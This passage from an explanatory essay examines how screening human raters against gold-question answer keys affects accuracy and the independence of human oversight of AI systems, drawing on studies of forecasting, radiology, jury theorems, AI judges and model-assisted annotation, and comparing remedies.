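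Benton also used the gap between the two sets of marks to estimate how much agreement a board can expect. On an 80-mark paper with four 20-mark questions, the definitive mark and the juniors' average would differ by about 3.3 marks. These are the two best available estimates of what a script deserves, so a board cannot reasonably expect an individual examiner to come closer than that to the definitive mark.

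### Diagnoses and forecasts

The best evidence that agreement reflects skill comes from fields where the truth emerges later. Kurvers and colleagues found that agreement correlated with accuracy in radiology and forecasting. They used at least a year of follow-up records to establish which of the radiologists' patients had cancer, and they judged the forecasts by what happened.

The researchers also tested whether agreement could be used to select people. They chose those who agreed most with the others on one set of cases, then measured their accuracy on different cases. In all four datasets, the chosen people were more accurate than average, even when the researchers kept as many as half of the candidates, and the advantage grew when they kept fewer. Under majority voting, groups of three people who usually agreed were also more accurate than groups of three who often disagreed, mainly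 because their members were individually more accurate.

Kurvers and colleagues found that good performers resembled one another, while poor performers went wrong in many different ways. This explains why agreement identifies good performers so well when people make different mistakes. Using simulations and mathematical arguments, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) likewise find in *How wise is the crowd* that agreement is good evidence of accuracy and competence when people make independent, unbiased estimates.

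In forecasting, agreement can show who is skilled sooner than outcomes can. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Ines forecasts 70% and Jonas forecasts 90%. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| | Ines (70%) | Jonas (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the event happens | 0.09 | 0.01 |
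| Score if it doesn't | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Average over many such events | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Score against a crowd average of 65% | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| Score against a crowd average of 85% | 0.0225 | 0.0025 |

Ines is the better forecaster, but Jonas has a 70% chance of getting the better score on any one event. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, a newsletter article, researchers need about 100 questions to distinguish consistently good forecasters from lucky ones. *Proxy scoring* replaces the outcome with an estimate such as the crowd's average forecast. If that average is 65%, one question is enough to put Ines ahead, and researchers can score it before the outcome is known.

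This seems to work with real forecasts. In data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* found that proxy scores predicted people's later accuracy almost as well as scores based on true outcomes. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* found that small groups of forecasters, or even single forecasters, chosen by a similar method could come close to the accuracy of much larger crowds.

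If the crowd is overconfident and says 85%, as in the last row of the table, Jonas appears to be the better forecaster because he shares its mistake.

### When most people are wrong

Agreement identified good performers in these studies because most people were right on most cases. In Kurvers and colleagues' data, it failed on the "wicked" cases, where most people were wrong. Suppose that on 90% of cases, 85% of the crowd is right, and on the other 10%, only 20% is right. An agreement score could then identify good performers overall and still rank the best person below a less accurate one.

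| Person | Accuracy | Average agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Right on every case | 100% | 78.5% |
| Right on all the ordinary cases, wrong on all the wicked ones | 90% | 84.5% |
| Right on 70% of ordinary cases and 20% of wicked ones | 65% | 64.4% |

Agreement easily identifies the weakest person but ranks the most accurate one second. A study of a large group with few wicked cases could therefore find a strong overall correlation between agreement and accuracy, even if agreement was a poor guide to accuracy at the top of the scale. The MSCEIT was also weakest there.

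Asking people how confident they are is unlikely to solve the problem. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people after they had answered separately and took the more confident person's answer to each question. This usually improved on the individuals' answers. But when most people were wrong, it did worse than the better member of the pair, because confidence depended more on how widely others shared an answer than on whether it was correct.

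A more promising method, from the economist Drazen Prelec and colleagues, asks people both for their own answer and for how many others will agree with them. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* describes it as a way to find the right answer when a majority outvotes the experts. The method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 20% of raters, including Cleo, think the stranger's question about someone's daughter is a threat and correctly expect 20% to say so, while the other 80% expect only 5%. The average prediction is 8%, but 20% answer "threat", so the method selects it.

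The method assumes that people who know the right answer also understand that others may miss it. If 20% of raters had misread the instructions but knew their reading was unusual, the figures would be the same and the method would select their wrong answer.

### What carries over to gold questions

The results from medicine and forecasting support gold questions most strongly when the task has a factual answer, the raters are fairly competent as a group, and few of them share the key's errors. Checking whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a medicine is similar to the task in the research on radiologists, but judging whether a joke is offensive is closer to scoring the emotional intelligence test, because no later event will settle the answer.

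The selection rule also differs, because Kurvers and colleagues kept the people with the highest agreement, however high or low it was. A fixed pass mark can reject almost everyone if it is too high for the key. Keeping the top half avoids this, but it may still select the wrong people.

Gains in average accuracy also don't show how many skilled people a screen rejects. The correlation between accuracy and agreement gives a rough estimate if the two follow a joint normal distribution. With the radiologists' correlation of 0.56, keeping the half with the highest agreement would reject about 20% of the most accurate quarter. With the forecasters' correlation of 0.84, it would reject about 4%. Choosing half at random would reject 50%, so screening by agreement is much better than chance in both cases. But losing one in five of the most accurate people is serious if they are the ones a requester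 most needs.

*The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that researchers can evaluate forecasters by asking what they expect others to believe. A requester could similarly separate judgment from conformity by asking raters for both their own answer and the answer they expect to find in the key. Cleo could then answer that the stranger's question is a threat but that it probably isn't marked as one in the key. If the requester scored only the second answer against the key, Cleo could show that she understood the requester's standard without giving up her own judgment.

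## What screening does to the independence of human oversight

AI developers use human ratings to train their systems and to check the results. The check can reveal a developer's own mistakes only if some of the raters don't share them. Averaging the answers of forty raters removes most of their errors if each rater misreads a few different messages. It doesn't correct an error that all forty make, such as missing the same veiled threat, and neither does hiring forty more people like them.

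### The effective number of raters

Suppose n raters make errors of the same typical size, and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ. If the errors were independent, averaging would divide their variance by n. When they are correlated, averaging divides it only by the *effective number of raters*:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between raters' errors | Effective number of 40 raters | Effective number of 400 raters |
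|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, hiring ten times as many people adds almost nothing.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula from survey sampling to nine AI judges from seven model families. On three sets of questions about what a short text implies, the nine counted as only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. Ten human votes on the same questions counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The human figures imply correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, so forty people would count as about five to ten independent raters. The true correlations could be higher because Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most people made did not count as an error.

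Hossain, Yousefi and Lim point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) that the effective number doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that used AI judges to check product data, 21 judge configurations counted as about 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge.

### Jury theorems and shared influences

The classic argument for trusting many judges is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters decide independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises toward one as the group grows.

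A secret ballot doesn't guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who have never met can cast correlated votes because they share evidence or ways of thinking. A very large group is then only as reliable as the evidence and ways of thinking its members share. If their shared evidence is misleading in 15% of cases, the majority will be wrong in about 15% of them.

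Boland, Proschan and Tong modelled a simple form of dependence in 1989. Each voter follows an *opinion leader* with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgment. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is

ρ = π²

A correlation of 0.1 therefore means that voters follow the leader about 32% of the time, and a correlation of 0.3 means about 55%. When the leader is wrong, a voter with accuracy p is right with probability (1 − π)p. If that probability is below one half, adding voters makes the group more likely to repeat the leader's mistake. For voters who are right 80% of the time, this happens when π exceeds 0.375, or a correlation of about 0.14.

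Shared influences aren't always harmful. Estlund (1994) argues in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that an opinion leader's presence doesn't easily settle whether votes are independent. If feedback on a gold question teaches every rater to click the links in a chatbot's answer, they can all become more accurate without picking up the requester's mistakes.

Raters who make different mistakes can be more useful than their individual accuracy suggests. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes Ladha's 1992 result that negative dependence between groups, where one group tends to be right when another is wrong, can raise a majority's accuracy even if some voters are poorly informed.

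### How one key raises the correlation

A gold-question screen can correlate raters' errors without influencing anyone, because it can select people who already think alike. The earlier quiz had 31 questions, a pass mark of 27 and a key that is right 85% of the time. Suppose 20% of applicants are copiers, who agree with the key on 95% of questions, and the other 80% make independent errors. Both groups are right 81.5% of the time.

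| | Forty random applicants | Forty who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Copiers | 8 | about 34 |
| Average correlation between errors | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Effective number of raters | 20 | 2 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | over 99% | 85% |

The screen leaves individual accuracy unchanged but makes the group's majority vote much less accurate. Among the forty random applicants, independent raters outvote the copiers when the key is wrong. Among the forty who passed, the majority almost always gives the key's answer, so it is right only as often as the key is. The example is extreme, partly because the independent raters share no errors. A quiz of clear-cut questions would do much less damage.

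Selecting for accuracy slightly increased how often Kohli's AI judges shared errors. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number of independent judges fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Seven judges with the original correlation would have had an effective number of 2.09, so having fewer judges explains only part of the drop.

The closest human comparison shows no sign of the same effect. OpenAI's screened labelers for InstructGPT agreed with one another less often than its unscreened labelers did. However, agreement between raters isn't the same as correlation between their errors, and OpenAI couldn't calculate that correlation because it had no independent record of the right answers.

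### What agreement proves

For independent raters with the same accuracy p on yes/no questions, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right when it wins by d votes:

P(majority is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

If five independent raters, each right 81.5% of the time, all give the same answer, they are wrong about 0.06% of the time. If five copiers with the same accuracy all agree, they are wrong 15% of the time. A reader who sees only the matching answers can't tell which group produced them.

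Kohli found a similar gap in real data. All nine AI judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions in one dataset, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

High agreement within a group of raters doesn't show that another group would agree with them. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared SummEval's expert and crowdworker panels. Each panel's average ratings were reliable by the usual standards, but the correlation between the two panels' averages was only 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the criterion. An AI judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A developer could therefore report that the judge agreed well with people or hardly at all, depending on which panel it hired.

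The experts may well have been the better raters. Unlike the crowdworkers' scores, theirs distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries. The experts had also seen one another's earlier scores, which probably increased their agreement. But a developer could not have told from the agreement within each panel which one to trust.

### From the requester's view to human approval

The requester who equated threats with violent words shows how a mistake can travel from one person's view into a report of human approval.

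| Step | What happens | Can raters still correct the requester? |
|---|---|---|
| View | The requester thinks threats contain violent words | Yes |
| Key | The requester marks the stranger's question about a daughter as harmless | Yes, if the requester takes objections seriously |
| Admission | Ada passes and Cleo fails | Hardly, on messages like this one |
| Training or evaluation | The reward model learns from raters like Ada, or they grade the finished system | No |
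| Report | The developer announces that human raters approved the system | No |

Human ratings stop being a check on the requester mainly when gold questions screen raters for admission. Until then, Cleo could have exposed the mistake, but afterwards the ratings contain little dissent for the reward model to learn from. If the same screen selects the raters who evaluate the finished system, they will probably approve the system's failure to flag the stranger's question.

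The raters can still provide a useful check on the system by noticing when it produces nonsense, ignores a user's request or departs from the requester's standard. They can also correct the requester on matters unrelated to the quiz. If the quiz contains only clear-cut questions, Cleo may pass, and her dissenting answers will be recorded. The developer can still lose them by keeping only the majority vote of five raters.

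*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favour their own output, removed annotators who repeatedly failed attention checks. The remaining annotators' scores matched those of a more experienced team 91% of the time on average, and the paper concludes from this that the annotators understood the guidelines equally well. It then uses the annotators' average scores as the reference for measuring the AI judges' bias. The 91% agreement is good evidence that both teams applied the guidelines in the same way, but not that the guidelines identify the better answers.

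The choice of raters can change many individual labels without visibly changing a summary such as a model ranking. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the choices of crowdworkers and screened experts on the same pairs of AI answers. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, yet the ranking of the six AI models didn't change. Jha calculates that a ranking of ten models would have had an 86% chance of changing, because the models' scores would have been closer together.

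A reward model learns from individual choices, so the selection of raters could affect it even when the ranking is stable. Jha conjectures that this happens but did not test it. However, three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points.

Shared errors can also make the final report look too certain. When Hossain and colleagues compared sets of AI answers, a test that treated every judge's vote as separate evidence found a significant difference in up to 28% of cases where a test that allowed for shared errors did not. Developers can make the same mistake with human votes.

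### Applying a policy and judging quality

Oversight also needs competent raters who follow instructions. Suppose a developer's policy says that a chatbot must suggest asking a pharmacist whenever it states a medicine's dose. A rater checking answers against this policy should apply it as written, even if the rater thinks it is too cautious. The policy's author decides what it means, so the rater's job is to match the author's answers, except where the answer key contains mistakes. A high pass mark is therefore reasonable for this task.

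The developer's authority doesn't settle whether the dose is correct or whether the answer would help a worried parent. If the developer screens raters for agreement on these questions, it may remove people who know more about medicine or worried parents.

Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, draw a similar distinction in education research. They expect high agreement on tasks that need little interpretation, such as counting a student's words, but accept lower agreement on whether a student is confused. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear definitions rather than requiring a fixed level of agreement. They also warn that a team can agree perfectly because its members share a bias. If everyone defines engagement as raising a hand, they will all overlook quiet students who are paying attention.

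The two kinds of task often overlap, because written policies leave cases undecided. The BeaverTails researchers and their raters initially disagreed about whether a factual error made an answer harmful. The researchers could settle this by adding a rule, and raters who followed it would be applying the policy correctly. But their ratings would then show that an answer complied with the rule, not necessarily that people considered it harmless.

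Even for questions of quality, independence has to compete with skill. Hossain and colleagues compared three leading AI models with a mixed panel of eleven that also included weaker ones:

| | Three leading models | Mixed panel of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges, general test | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Majority accuracy, general test | 93.3% | 91.5% |
| Effective number of judges, safety test | 1.4 | 3.1 |
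| Majority accuracy, safety test | 68.0% | 71.3% |

On the general test, the leading models were so much better than the weaker models that their accuracy outweighed their shared errors. On the safety test their advantage was much smaller, and the mixed panel did better. Both differences in majority accuracy could be due to chance, since the tests had only 400 and 300 items. Still, they are a good reason not to give up screening altogether, because a requester who admits careless people just to vary the errors may end up with worse ratings.

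### When raters depend on a model

Raters' errors can also become correlated when the raters see the same AI model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, annotators labelled 200 excerpts from New York community conversations about health and vaccines, choosing from 20 labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

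Without suggestions, these majorities chose 40% of the labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 had assigned. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, the figure rose to 81–87%, depending on how the labels were presented. It was also high when annotators were told that the suggestions came from AI.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the people's labels, as a developer might. The F1 score they used runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. The model was the same in both cases, so the higher score reflects its influence on the labels.

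The suggestions also made the annotators look more certain. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, the five annotators unanimously chose 38% of them, compared with 8% without suggestions. Annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers, although they worked no faster.

A gold-question screen would probably not have detected the influence. Each annotator answered two test questions, chosen because nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed on them. About 12% of these answers were wrong, with no significant difference between annotators who saw suggestions and those who didn't.

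The suggestions may have improved some labels, since people can overlook one of 20 themes, but the experiment had no independent right answers to check this against. It also used crowdworkers on a deliberately subjective task, and specialists might resist suggestions more often.

#### Screening people against a model

A model's answers can also replace the requester's answer key. *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset published in November 2026, for which annotators, mostly master's students, matched phrases in car adverts to features in the manufacturer's catalogue. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash repeated all 5,440 matching tasks, and the researchers used its answers to screen 44 annotator identities.

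The researchers had first measured the model's chance-corrected agreement with people, which was 0.68, compared with 0.64 between two people. Their preregistered rule was to flag an identity only if it agreed poorly with both the model and other annotators. This rule flagged nobody, because few tasks had answers from more than one person. The researchers then removed two identities based only on their low agreement with the model. One, from a pilot session, had an agreement of 0.03 over six tasks, and the other had 0.23 over 24.

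Both removals appear to have been correct. The researchers reviewed every affected record by hand and found that the two raters had misread the task. They had habitually selected unrelated features together. For example, they matched "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel. No reasonable reading of the catalogue would support such choices, so the two raters were not skilled dissenters.

The case is good evidence that a model can help find people who have misunderstood a fairly factual task. It provides little evidence about skilled dissent, because the screen removed only two identities. The researchers also replaced the 30 records from those identities with the model's answers, which made the human data slightly more dependent on the model. To limit this problem, they built a separate test set that excluded every advert with a replaced record.

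Screening raters more strictly for agreement with the model would have been risky. A later audit examined 60 disagreements between the human labels and a smaller model trained on Gemini's labels. About a third came from errors in the human labels, but the rest included real mistakes by the model. A strict screen could have counted such mistakes against raters who had labeled the items correctly.

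### What the remedies cost and protect

| Remedy | Main cost | What it protects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions with checkable answers | Research for each question | Anyone who gets the facts right | Skill at questions of judgment |
| Keys from several independent authors | More writing and fewer usable questions | Raters who disagree with one author's mistake | Mistakes that all the authors share |
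| Reviewing failed candidates' reasons | Skilled reviewers' time | Dissenters like Cleo | Good raters who explain themselves badly |
| Adjusting for severity instead of excluding | Overlapping ratings and analysis | Harsh or lenient raters like Ben | Dissenters like Cleo |
| Admitting a random sample of those who fail | Pay for some careless work | A source of ratings that the key didn't select | Mistakes shared by nearly all applicants |

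Questions with checkable answers are the best basis for excluding raters, such as whether a link works, whether a quotation appears in a document or whether a sum is correct. Raters who answer correctly will pass even if they disagree with the requester about everything else. The requester still has to check the facts, and passing shows only that a rater can check them too.

An answer key can be much more reliable if several people write it separately. Suppose three people each answer yes/no questions correctly 85% of the time and make independent errors. All three will agree on about 62% of the questions, and 99.5% of those shared answers will be right. The requester can count only those questions toward the pass mark and accept either answer on the rest. But three colleagues who learned the same faulty rule will agree on its mistakes, so the key's writers should come from different backgrounds.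 *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) also warns that even unanimous labels may be unreliable when only a few people rate each item.

Reading failed candidates' explanations for their answers would identify Cleo most directly, because she could explain why the stranger's question is menacing. At two minutes per explanation, reading three from each of 100 failed candidates would take ten hours. The reader should not be whoever wrote the answer key, since that person may reject a good explanation for the same reason they got the answer wrong.

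**Severity adjustment** keeps harsh and lenient raters in the pool, and it takes little extra work if they already rate some of the same items. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that professional raters of English-to-German translations had average scores within 20% of the overall mean, and suggests that a statistical model could reduce the differences. Such a model can't correct a mistake in the answer key about which messages are threatening.

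Admitting **a random sample of people who fail** is the only remedy in the table that doesn't require anyone to recognise a good dissenter in advance. The requester should analyse this sample's ratings separately. In the earlier example, replacing ten of the forty admitted raters with people who had failed would raise the effective number of raters only from about 2 to 3.3, and the copiers would still win the majority vote. But where the key was wrong, most of the ten would disagree with the copiers, which would give the requester a reason to recheck those questions.

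Better statistical analysis of ratings already collected can't fully replace these measures. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and estimating each judge's error rates. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find shared errors and choose a voting method, but someone still has to obtain those answers independently.

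Keeping raters independent of a model requires changing the order of work. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes that people first decide what information a good answer needs and that a model then search many answers for it. People form their own view before they see the model's judgment, and the model does most of the repetitive work. Dietz presents a prototype but does not measure how much it reduces the model's influence. Because people choose the criteria after reading AI-written answers, they could still overlook something that all the answers leave out.
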